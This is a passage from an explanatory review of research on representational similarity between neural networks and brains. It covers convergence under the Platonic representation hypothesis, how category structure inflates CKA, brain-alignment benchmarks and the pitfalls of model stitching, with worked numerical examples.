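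*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper introduces a measure meant to be global but that still ignores distances. For each model, the researchers found the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the shortest total length. A tree on 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

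After calibration, this score also rose with model size, and all 204 pairs of models scored above chance. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

The tree is less global than this suggests, though. If no two distances are equal, it links every input to its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least half of the tree's links join an input to its nearest neighbour. This may help explain why the tree scores and the ordinary nearest-neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure. A score based only on links between distant inputs would be a stronger test.

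Their second result supports Gröger and colleagues. They gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d-\log \tilde d'|}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $\tilde d$ and $\tilde d'$ are the link's lengths in the two models after scaling, and a smaller $\tau$ requires closer agreement for the same weight. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for $\tau=1$, 0.39 for $\tau=0.1$ and almost 0 for $\tau=0.01$. At these three settings, the average nearest-neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted value, and the tree score fell to 83%, 35% and 6%.

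Any imperfect match would score lower under a stricter requirement, so You and colleagues relied more on the trend with model size, which also flattened. At the strictest setting, $\tau=0.0001$, a link counts for little unless its lengths agree to within a few hundredths of a percent. Few links can pass this test except by luck, and that randomness would also weaken a trend. The milder settings are more informative and suggest that models share relations between inputs much more than exact distances.

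### Categories can dominate CKA

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that when the images cover many categories, CKA mostly measures whether both models separate those categories. Any competent image classifier does this, whatever else it represents, so CKA can also be high without the models converging on a representation of reality.

*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, a winning entry in the 2026 Re-Align challenge on representational similarity, explains the mathematics. Write the activations as

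$$X=M+W,$$

where $M$ contains the average activations for each image's category and $W$ contains each image's deviation from its category average. If the categories are far apart, $M$ dominates the table of dot products. If all the images belong to one category, every row of $M$ is the same, so centring removes it and CKA depends only on $W$.

Suppose two models agree perfectly on where ten categories lie but have nothing in common in how they arrange the images within each category. Half of the variance lies between categories, spread evenly over nine directions, and half lies within them, spread evenly over 90. With enough images, linear CKA is

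$$\frac{1/9}{1/9+1/90}=\frac{10}{11}\approx0.91.$$

If the comparison used images from only one category, the score would be 0.

The challenge entry used this effect to make vision models look different. It selected 1,000 images from 6,250 pictures of dogs and their wild relatives, and the average CKA across about 141 models fell to 0.45. Part of this drop came from using an optimizer to choose the images on which the models disagreed most. Some category structure also remained, because ImageNet, on which many of these classifiers were trained, labels dog breeds as separate categories.

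Another team's entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, shows how easily a dataset with a few broad categories can mislead. The team chose 20 models for high CKA on a dataset with ten easily separated categories, where they averaged 0.96. The same models averaged 0.75 on a dataset with 100 categories and 0.68 on the challenge's hidden images. The team used 500 images from each known dataset, so sample size doesn't explain the drop from 0.96 to 0.75.

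*Dogs aren't Cars* also reports that the models most alike under CKA were those with the lowest capacity, the opposite of what one would expect from the Platonic hypothesis. In *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the winning entry for finding 20 similar models, an optimizer selected mostly small convolutional networks, with an average similarity of 0.76. The proposed explanation is that small models lack the capacity for unusual representations, so they rely on the category structure that every classifier needs.

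That explanation is untested. The winning set also includes a 50-layer network and VGG11, an older design with more than 100 million parameters, so low capacity describes it only loosely. The winning team reports that sets of vision transformers did much worse, but it never submitted such a set and tested them only on substitute images. The other team did submit one, and its transformers averaged 0.70 on the hidden images, not far below the winning 0.76. Large networks may also score lower because a few images with huge activations dominate their representations, as in the block pattern that Nguyen and colleagues found. The evidence is also informal, because the Re-Align Workshop's *Announcing Accepted Re-align Challenge Reports* describes only a light review of seven submissions.

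Even so, the result shows that a high CKA doesn't require strong models. Two weak classifiers that agree on broad categories can score higher than two better ones that make finer distinctions in different ways.

### How far similarity carries over to other images

Since the score depends on the images, Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on another. They computed linear CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, and correlated the scores for every pair of datasets. The mean correlation was 0.756, so relative similarity usually carries over, but with many exceptions. Model pairs with moderate similarity varied most across datasets.

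The training objective affected the consistency of similarities the most, and architecture and model size mattered much less. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and less consistent among models trained to classify images or to match images with text.

Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether more similar models have more similar accuracy. The relation was strong on datasets that cover a single kind of subject, highly variable on datasets with many kinds, and consistently weak on specialized images such as microscope slides of tissue. This fits the account of category structure, because broad categories can't inflate CKA when all the images show the same kind of thing. The score may then depend more on the fine distinctions that the task requires. But even where the relation is strong, high similarity only suggests that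 two models are about equally accurate, and both could be poor.

### Why strong models might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and to find it. Training also favours simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this preference is stronger in larger models.

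Yamins and Nayebi make the first reason precise with their contravariance theory. Besides the theorem on matching neurons, they prove "zippering theorems", which show that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task without spare neurons, and their last layers match up to a linear transformation, then their earlier layers must match in the same way. This would extend the earlier result that models with identical output probabilities usually have linearly equivalent last layers, so that similar behaviour would imply similar internal processing throughout the network. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable.

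This is a serious argument for convergence, but real networks often have spare neurons, and a linear match doesn't guarantee the same neighbours or a high CKA. The theory also implies only that models that solve the same hard task will be similar, not that a model with a similar representation can solve the task.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies a type of linear network that can converge perfectly, but finds that most of the solutions with the lowest possible training error are not "platonic". Good performance alone doesn't make such networks converge, so training must also favour particular solutions. Braun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their two-layer networks.

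A rival explanation starts from the data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to explain alignment fully, because a representation also depends on the inputs. One way the data could matter is through noise. Suppose two models each learn the same feature with independent errors. If the signal-to-noise ratio is $r$, meaning that the feature's variance is $r$ times that of the error, the correlation between the two models' versions is

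$$\frac{r}{1+r}.$$

When the ratio of signal variance to error variance is 1, the correlation is 0.5. If the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, four times as many examples raise the ratio to 4 and the correlation to 0.8. The models become more alike simply because each has learned the feature more accurately, even if the task allows many other solutions.

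Under both explanations, alignment and performance would rise together, so the correlation between them can't show which is right. The experiment with longer captions is more informative because it changed the inputs while keeping the models fixed. Alignment rose, so at least part of an alignment score depends on how much information the test inputs provide.

### Alignment as an index of ability

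Alignment isn't a reliable measure of ability, although the nearest-neighbour score can roughly order language models that differ a lot in ability. The score had a correlation of about 0.85 with a ranking of models by how well they predict text. That correlation survived calibration, but it comes from 12 models in three families, all released by 2023. Neither Huh and colleagues nor Gröger and colleagues tested whether the score can rank models of similar quality. Researchers can also measure how well a model predicts text directly, without labels or a vision model.

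Alignment can also fall as ability rises. CLIP, a vision model that OpenAI trained on images with their captions, aligned better with language models than the other vision models. Further training to classify images reduced this alignment, although such training normally improves classification. Ranking the two versions by alignment would therefore probably put the worse classifier first.

The mistakes of more accurate language models tend to overlap more, so a model can resemble strong models partly by sharing their faults. A system can also be excellent without resembling them. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among models that perform well on many tasks, and note that a system for predicting protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane. A low alignment score between those two systems would not indicate how well either one works.

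## Does similarity to brains show what a model can do?

People and monkeys are very good at recognizing objects. Across a wide range of networks, those whose activity is more similar to activity in human and monkey brains also tend to recognize objects more accurately. Among networks that are already accurate, this relation can level off or even reverse, depending on how researchers measure similarity.

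### How researchers score a network against a brain

Researchers show pictures to an animal or a person and record activity from several regions of the visual cortex. In primates, the signals pass from V1, which handles basic visual features, through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). The researchers then run the same pictures through a network, choose a layer for each region, and compare the two sets of responses.

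One common method is regression. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, applied it to data from Brain-Score, a public collection of benchmarks. They used recordings from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT, made while monkeys viewed 2,560 images. They fitted a linear regression on 90% of the images to predict the recorded responses from the network's activations. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual responses on the other 10%, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recordings. If the correlation is 0.6 and the highest possible is 0.8, the score is 0.75. The other common method is RSA, which involves no fitting.

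Many benchmarks also score behaviour. Gokce and Schrimpf trained a simple classifier on each network's activations and checked whether the classifier confused the same objects as primates. This score compares decisions instead of neural activity, so it is closer to a measure of ability.

Neural and behavioural scores often disagree. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 vision models on 69 measures of similarity to people or monkeys, and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. Brain-Score ranked models by the average of their neural and behavioural scores. Behavioural scores explained 95% of the variance in this average and neural scores explained 33%, because behavioural scores differed more between models. The top two models in the ranking were only 71st and 75th on neural similarity.

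### Behaviour keeps improving while neural similarity levels off

Earlier studies of scale mostly compared published models that differed in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf instead trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying the architecture, the number of parameters and the amount of data. Some networks learned from a single image per category and others from the full ImageNet or EcoSet collections, which each have over a million photos. The researchers then fitted a curve to each kind of score:

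$$S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,\tilde C^{-0.06},\qquad S_{\text{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,\tilde C^{-0.16}.$$

Here $\tilde C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided by $10^{13}$. The curves give roughly these scores:

| Training operations | Behavioural similarity | Neural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

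The behavioural curve approaches a perfect score, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. The neural curve never exceeds 0.48. Neural similarity also levelled off in networks that learned without labels, and different architectures ended up with similar scores.

Behavioural similarity closely followed accuracy on the networks' own classification task. Neural similarity rose with accuracy at first and then flattened, so it can help distinguish poor networks from good ones but not rank the good ones. Even below that plateau, neural similarity is hard to interpret as ability, because some convolutional networks scored fairly high before any training, when they couldn't yet recognize anything.

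Scale most improved the match to behaviour, followed by IT, V4, V2 and V1. An average over regions can therefore hide continued improvement in IT when V1 scores don't change. Adding data helped more than adding parameters, but the kind of data mattered. Training on handwritten digits, for example, barely changed the scores.

### A study that finds alignment still rising

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with functional MRI scans of four people looking at photos of natural scenes. The vision models processed the photos, and the language models processed their captions. Brain alignment correlated at 0.53 with the vision models' ImageNet accuracy and at 0.89 with the language models' average score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Shen and colleagues report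 that alignment continues to rise as performance approaches the limits of these tests, and suggest that models may become more brain-like even after their test scores stop improving.

Shen and colleagues' fitted curves don't support that last suggestion, that alignment keeps growing after accuracy reaches its ceiling. If it did, a graph of alignment against accuracy would get steeper towards the right. They found that a logarithmic curve, which gets flatter, fits better than a straight line for both kinds of model, and they describe this as diminishing returns.

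Alignment can also plateau even when it correlates highly with accuracy. Suppose eight networks have accuracies of 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. Their alignment rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.45 over the first five and then stays at 0.45. The correlation is 0.92, but the last four networks have the same alignment, so it can't be used to tell which of them is best. Gokce and Schrimpf found positive correlations between accuracy and similarity in every brain region, alongside their plateau.

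The remaining disagreement could come from several differences between the studies:

| | Gokce and Schrimpf | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brain data | Electrodes in monkeys | MRI scans of people |
| Measure | Linear regression | CKA with a nonlinear kernel |
| Regions | V1, V2, V4 and IT | The best-matching 5% of 180 regions |
| Layer | Chosen for each region | Three quarters of the way through the model |
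| Models | Vision networks trained under controlled conditions | Published vision and language models |

The choice of brain regions may matter a lot. The second study scores each model on the regions it matches best, so two models can get similar scores from different parts of the brain. The first study averages over a fixed set of visual regions, including V1 and V2, where scale helped least. The published models also differ in training data and methods, so something other than accuracy could raise alignment. The highest correlation comes from language models, which the first study didn't include. Neither study tested the same models with both procedures, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

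Shen and colleagues also followed models during training and found that alignment rose before performance. In the Pythia family of language models, alignment stabilized after about 10% of the training text, when scores on two language tests were about half their eventual maximum. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards ability. The order of events alone can't establish this, because an early rise could reflect general features of the inputs. An alignment score that stabilizes this early also can't distinguish a partly trained model from a much more capable finished one.

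### Pictures that make different systems look alike

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe two problems with RSA. The first, which they call a mimic effect, is that two systems can respond to completely different features of the pictures and still get a high similarity score because those features happen to vary together.

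Suppose one network recognizes dogs, cats, planes and ships by their shapes. Its activations for the two animals are 2 units apart, as are those for the two vehicles, and each animal is 20 units from each vehicle. Another network uses only the position of a coloured dot added to each image, at 0 for dogs, 1 for cats, 10 for planes and 11 for ships. If its activations are as far apart as the dots, the correlation between the two networks' pairwise distances is 0.99. If the dot is instead at 10 for cats and 1 for planes, the correlation is −0.50, although both networks still recognize all four categories.

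Dujmović and colleagues did much the same with real networks, training one on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos and others on copies in which a single pixel revealed the category. The networks trained on the altered copies classified photos perfectly with the pixel and almost at chance without it. When the researchers placed the pixels to mirror the first network's distances between categories, these networks' RSA scores with the first network were about as high as those between two normally trained networks. With other placements, the scores were much lower.

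When the same trick was tried with brain data, networks that relied entirely on a small patch in each picture matched recordings from monkeys' IT cortex as well as a network trained normally on ImageNet and the experiment's own pictures did. Yet they couldn't recognize the objects once the patch was removed.

Dujmović and colleagues had used the monkeys' own responses to decide where to put the patches, which one could object to. In their last experiment, they used only the natural hierarchy of categories, placing the pixels for different kinds of animate things near one another and those for inanimate things further away. This placement was enough to match human IT recordings as well as a normally trained network did. Real features could have a similar effect, because cats and dogs resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a plane.

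The second problem is a modulation effect, in which the score for the same two systems depends on the test pictures. The networks trained on pixels had low RSA scores with the normally trained network on photos without the pixels, even when their scores on photos with the pixels were near the maximum.

These experiments show that confounds can produce high RSA scores. As Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments do not show that confounds explain the similarities found in earlier studies. Also, the monkeys and people saw the original pictures, while the networks saw versions with added patches or pixels. Inferences from RSA scores can therefore be wrong, but the experiments do not show how often they are in practice.

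### Comparing only the signals used for a decision

Decision variable correlation avoids part of this problem by ignoring activity that is irrelevant to a chosen task. Qian and colleagues applied it to recordings from two monkeys that viewed 3,200 pictures of eight kinds of object. The method has four steps:

1. Take two categories, such as cars and boats, and reduce each system's responses to 25 principal directions.
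2. Find the direction that best separates the two categories in each system.
3. Calculate where each picture lies along that direction. This number is the decision variable, and a value near the middle means the picture is hard to classify.
4. Correlate the two systems' decision variables separately within each category, then average over all categories and pairs.

Correlating within each category matters because two systems that only agree on which pictures show cars would otherwise get a high score. The measure shows whether they also rate the same cars as more or less boat-like.

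Noise lowers the correlation, so Qian and colleagues split each system's neurons into two halves and computed

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}.$$

The numerator is the geometric mean of the correlations between halves of different systems, and the denominator, $r_{\text{self}}$, is the geometric mean of the correlations between the two halves of each system. Suppose the halves of a monkey's recording correlate at 0.64 and those of a network at 1, so $r_{\text{self}}$ is 0.8. A correlation of 0.24 between monkey and network becomes 0.24/0.8 = 0.30.

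| Compared with monkey V4 and IT | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The other monkey | 0.57 |
| 43 networks trained normally on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| 9 networks trained to resist misleading changes to images | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger or more varied data | 0.24 |

Among the 43 ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70), so choosing the most monkey-like network would usually mean choosing one of the weaker classifiers.

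Gokce and Schrimpf used V4 and IT recordings from the same original experiment but found a plateau instead of a decline. The choice of measure may explain the difference, since regression counts any predictable part of a brain response, while decision variable correlation counts only what helps to separate the categories. The choice of networks may matter too, because Gokce and Schrimpf included many trained on very little data.

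Qian and colleagues also offer an explanation for earlier findings that training on richer data makes networks behave more like people. Those studies used error consistency on distorted pictures, and a large accuracy gap between networks and people limits how high that score can go. Networks trained on richer data classify distorted pictures more accurately, so the gap shrinks and the score can rise even if the networks haven't become more human-like in other ways.

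The negative correlation comes from only two monkeys, with 100 recorded neurons each, so it needs confirmation with more animals. The monkeys also viewed the pictures passively, and the objects may matter less to them than to people.

### Patterns across brain regions

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 image and video models with MRI scans of ten people watching short video clips. For most brain regions, several very different models scored about as well as the best one. When scored by linear regression, the top models matched or exceeded the score from predicting one person's brain responses from another's. When many models have similar scores for one region, researchers can check how each model relates to the other regions.

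Given that result, a plateau in regression scores may mean that a model already predicts the recorded activity as well as another brain does, even if much of that activity remains unpredicted. Höfling and colleagues saw no such ceiling for RSA, so they concentrated on that measure.

They propose comparing whole patterns of scores. For example, they take one person's V1 and calculate its similarity to V1, V2, V4 and other visual regions in another person. The resulting list of scores was much the same from one pair of people to the next. They make the same kind of list for a model's layer and correlate it with the brain's list.

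Suppose V1 in one brain has similarities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 to V1, V4 and IT in another. Two models both score 0.5 on V1. The first scores 0.3 on V4 and 0.15 on IT, which gives a pattern correlation of 1. The second scores 0.5 on V4 and 0.6 on IT, which gives −0.82. Only the first model matches V1's pattern of similarities across the regions. But its scores are half the brain's, so a model needs high scores as well as a matching pattern.

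None of the 47 models matched human brains on these patterns as well as human brains matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 family of video models had the highest average similarity scores but matched the patterns of most regions poorly. Requiring both a high score and a good pattern match left far fewer candidate models for most regions and usually excluded V-JEPA 2.

Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for predicting brain responses without working as the brain does. The pattern test is a stricter test of similarity to the brain, but it doesn't measure ability, so V-JEPA 2's poor result on it doesn't suggest that the model understands videos badly.

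### What can be decoded and how neurons encode it

Even a close match between two populations of neurons leaves open how individual neurons share the work. Suppose a model has one neuron for fraud and another for language, with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$. A second model has the activations

$$\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The second model's representation is a rotation and reflection of the first's, so linear CKA, Procrustes and distance-based RSA all give a perfect score. A linear readout can decode fraud and language equally well from both models, but the first has neurons specialized for one feature, while each neuron in the second responds to both.

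Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, created a similar difference through training. They trained small networks to read handwritten digits, half of them with an extra penalty that pushed neurons to specialize in particular digits. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. To compare how the networks encoded the digits, they treated each neuron as a point, placed according to its responses, and measured how well the two clouds of points matched in shape.

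| Similarity to the ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialized neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organization of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last measure detected the change. Researchers chose the other three partly because rotation doesn't affect their scores, which is fine when the question is what a population makes available to later layers. This insensitivity becomes a problem when someone uses a high score to argue that a model and a brain have the same circuits.

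The specialized networks were slightly less accurate on strongly blurred digits, averaging 28.2% compared with 31.8% for the ordinary networks. Neither the similarity scores nor accuracy on clear digits had revealed this difference. The extra penalty could have affected robustness in other ways, so the experiment doesn't establish that specialization caused the drop.

Bertram and colleagues found a much larger loss when they sampled neurons from animal recordings. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons often had RSA and CKA scores with the full population that were close to the maximum. The scores usually stayed high whether the sample covered the whole range of response types or only a few clusters of similar neurons. But in recordings from the visual cortex of mice shown moving striped patterns, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy was 0.80 with a sample covering the whole range and 0.20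 with one covering only a few clusters.

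## Does joining parts of two networks give a better test?

In stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and check whether the combined network can still do the task. This tests function directly, unlike geometric scores such as RSA and CKA, and avoids several of their faults. However, the combined network can succeed even when the two original networks rely on completely different information.

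### How stitching works

Stitching joins the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed it into a general way of comparing networks in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021).

1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer, and keep the sender's early layers and the receiver's late layers.
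3. Put a small connecting layer between them, usually one that can only apply a linear transformation and a constant shift.
4. Train the connecting layer, and nothing else, on the task's training data.
5. Run the hybrid on test data and compare its accuracy with the receiver's own.

If $f_{\le i}$ stands for the sender's first $i$ layers, $g_{>j}$ for the receiver's layers after layer $j$, and $T$ for the connecting layer, the hybrid computes

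$$h(x)=g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

The stitching penalty is how much less accurate the hybrid is than the receiver. If the receiver is right 94% of the time and the hybrid 92%, the penalty is two percentage points.

The connecting layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues checked this by using an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers. Retraining all the receiver's late layers failed the same check, because they could do well even with an untrained sender. Linear probes, by contrast, underrate early layers because they can't do the further processing that the receiver's remaining layers do in a hybrid.

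Stitching also seemed to address the complaint that geometric scores don't account for function. Adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a layer lowers CKA, but a connecting layer can give those neurons zero weight. A penalty of 3 points is also easier to interpret than the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8. Because the two networks have different roles, stitching might also show that one representation is better than another, not just different.

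### What the early studies concluded

Bansal and colleagues joined image networks that differed only in their random starts and found penalties of at most about 3%. On ImageNet, the penalty for joining networks trained without labels to one trained with them was at most about 5%. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the penalty never exceeded 3%, although CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Early layers trained on 25,000 images even improved a receiver trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues took these results as evidence that successful networks learn much the same internal representations, and that more data or a larger network produces better versions of them.

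Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) independently got similar results in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They also stitched a network to itself and trained the connecting layer to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA between the original and transformed activations fell below 0.7, and accuracy hardly changed.

They presented this as a warning about CKA, but it also applies to stitching. The receiver's late layers worked well on activations quite unlike the ones they normally receive, so a successful hybrid doesn't show that the connecting layer has reproduced the receiver's representation.

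### Joining layers that shouldn't match

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small image networks on CIFAR-10, each to over 90% accuracy, and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. Earlier work had joined only corresponding layers, but Hernandez and colleagues joined every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. They expected each sender layer to fit one or two nearby receiver layers.

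Late sender layers worked when joined to almost any earlier point in the receiver. The receiver could take activations that were nearly a finished answer, run them through layers that normally handle barely processed pixels, and still classify the image correctly. Joining an early sender layer to a much later point in the receiver worked less well.

Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Late layers might keep more detail about the image than people assume, or the connecting layer might "hack" the receiver with unnatural activations that happen to trigger the right answer. To test the second idea, they compared the hybrid's activations with the receiver's usual ones. The differences were typically in the expected direction, but too small and inconsistent to be conclusive.

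A little algebra shows why hacking is plausible. Suppose a late sender layer puts all photos of category $k$ at almost the same point $c_k$. If the ten points are linearly independent, there is a linear transformation with

$$T(c_k)=t_k$$

for any ten targets $t_k$ one likes. Let $t_k$ be the receiver's activations for one typical photo of that category. The receiver then sees the same cat whenever the sender sees any cat, and the hybrid is always right. The connecting layers in image networks have less freedom than this, because they apply one transformation at every position in the image, but they can exploit the same clustering. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, makes a similar objection: the connecting layer needs to produce only a small set of activations that are sufficient for the right behaviour, and can ignore the natural variation in the receiver's own.

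### Two ways to train the connecting layer

Training the connecting layer for accuracy is known as task loss matching. It minimizes the hybrid's average loss $\mathcal{L}$ against the correct labels $y$:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Direct matching ignores the labels and tries to reproduce the receiver's own activations at the joint:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|T(f_{\le i}(x))-g_{\le j}(x)\big\|.$$

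Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10. Their simplest check was whether each layer scored as most similar to itself. They also repeated the layer-matching test that Kornblith and colleagues had used to argue for CKA.

| Correct layer identified | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Another network, ResNet-18 | Another network, transformer |
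|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, and 8.3% of the time for the transformer, which has twelve. Under task loss matching, a layer's best replacement was often a different layer rather than the layer itself. The training started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the check every time, so training caused these failures.

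Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to tell a layer's normal activations from unfamiliar ones. For most pairs of layers, the detectors could separate the activations produced by task loss matching from the receiver's normal ones, often perfectly. This supports the hacking explanation much more strongly than the evidence Hernandez and colleagues had. Some layers received abnormal activations even when they were stitched to themselves and the connecting layer initially copied its input unchanged.

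Direct matching did well on tests modelled on those of Ding and colleagues, which check whether a measure tracks differences in probe accuracy. When the researchers deleted components from a layer, the rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.92 across six combinations of dataset and architecture, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. When they compared different layers and random starts, it was between 0.89 and 0.98. Both tests include large differences in probe accuracy, so these results don't show that direct matching can rank several good models.

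Direct matching can be too strict because it tries to match every direction, including variation that the receiver doesn't use. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it ruined accuracy at several layers where task loss matching preserved it. Task loss matching is less strict, so Balogh and Jelasity still recommend treating its failure as evidence that two layers are *not* functionally similar. That evidence is imperfect, because training may fail to find a good connecting layer even when one exists.

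### Networks that use different information

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) compares two networks known to use different information. The test images were handwritten digits, with a different background colour for each digit. One network had learned to use only colour and the other only shape. With the colour network as sender, the hybrid was more accurate on these images than the shape network alone, wherever the two were joined.

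The colour network's activations might still contain traces of the shapes, so Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain colour patches with no digits and joined it to a receiver trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the connecting layer on the colour patches. The hybrid classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99% on its own digits.

They went on to larger networks, and even replaced the sender with random vectors grouped into clusters, one per category:

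| Sender | Receiver | First joint | Third joint | Last joint | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise | ImageNet photos | 5% | 97% | 100% | 76% |
| Photos in ten categories | Birdsong | 15% | 25% | 88% | 78% |
| Photos with altered textures | ImageNet photos | 11% | 18% | 49% | 76% |

The noise has no content besides its clusters, yet it passes the test from the third joint onwards. When Smith and colleagues blurred the clusters by adding more noise, accuracy on the digit networks fell. They conclude that well-separated clusters probably explain these successes. The failure in the last row is consistent with this, because the sender there wasn't very accurate on its own images either.

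The experiments in the table depart from normal stitching because the connecting layer learns a task that the receiver never had. But the first colour experiment followed the usual procedure and still gave a false positive. It also undermines the idea that stitching can identify the better representation. With the roles reversed, the shape network improved on the colour network at some layers, so each would count as better than the other. Even stitching the shape network to itself raised its accuracy, which means the connecting layer itself contributed to the accuracy.

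### What the stitching penalty measures

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a precise account of what a penalty means when one measures it as loss instead of accuracy. Let $Z_1$ be the sender's representation, $Z_2$ the receiver's, $Y$ the correct answer, and $h_2$ the receiver's late layers. Then

$$I(Z_2\to Y\mid Z_1)=\max\Big(0,\ \min_T \text{loss}\big(h_2(T(Z_1))\big)-\text{loss}\big(h_2(Z_2)\big)\Big).$$

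The left side is the usable information about the answer that is in the receiver's representation but not in the sender's. Information is usable if $h_2$ can draw on it directly or through a permitted connecting layer. The equation follows almost immediately from this definition, because the lowest possible loss is the hybrid's when only $Z_1$ is available, and the lower of the hybrid's and the receiver's own when $Z_2$ is available too. The difference between these two losses is the value of adding $Z_2$.

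This quantity measures only one direction, which matters when one representation contains the other. Suppose the bank sorts letters into four equally full trays: English fraud, English honest, French fraud and French honest. Network A has one neuron for fraud and one for language, and always picks the right tray. Network B has only the fraud neuron, so it guesses the language and picks the right tray half the time.

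- With A as sender and B as receiver, the connecting layer passes on the fraud neuron and drops the language neuron. The hybrid is right 50% of the time, the same as B, so the penalty is zero.
- With B as sender and A as receiver, nothing in B can supply the language. The hybrid is right at most 50% of the time, compared with A's 100%.

If A's late layers split their probability evenly when the language neuron is neutral, the second hybrid's loss is $\ln 2$ higher than A's. This is one bit, the information in the yes-or-no fact that B lacks. Anyone who tried only the first direction would have concluded that the networks were equivalent.

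Almudévar and Ortega therefore divide each hybrid's accuracy by its receiver's and take the lower of the two ratios, which is 0.5 here. The score depends on the task. If the bank only wanted to know which letters were fraudulent, both hybrids would work perfectly and the score would be 1. They prove that similarity on a detailed task carries over to any coarser version of it, but not the reverse.

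Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. Many pairs stitched about equally well both ways, but a substantial number worked much better in one direction. Layers that could reconstruct each other almost perfectly nearly always stitched well, but many pairs that did not match closely also stitched well. They joined only networks of the same general type and included no transformers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) uses kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA, to derive a related bound on the error after stitching.

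Testing both directions doesn't solve the problem with the coloured digits. Colour and shape each completely determine the label on those images, so both networks have all the information about it and both penalties can be zero. That result is correct for the label on the tested images, but it doesn't show that both networks will cope equally well with new colours.

### Using inputs that the sender can't tell apart

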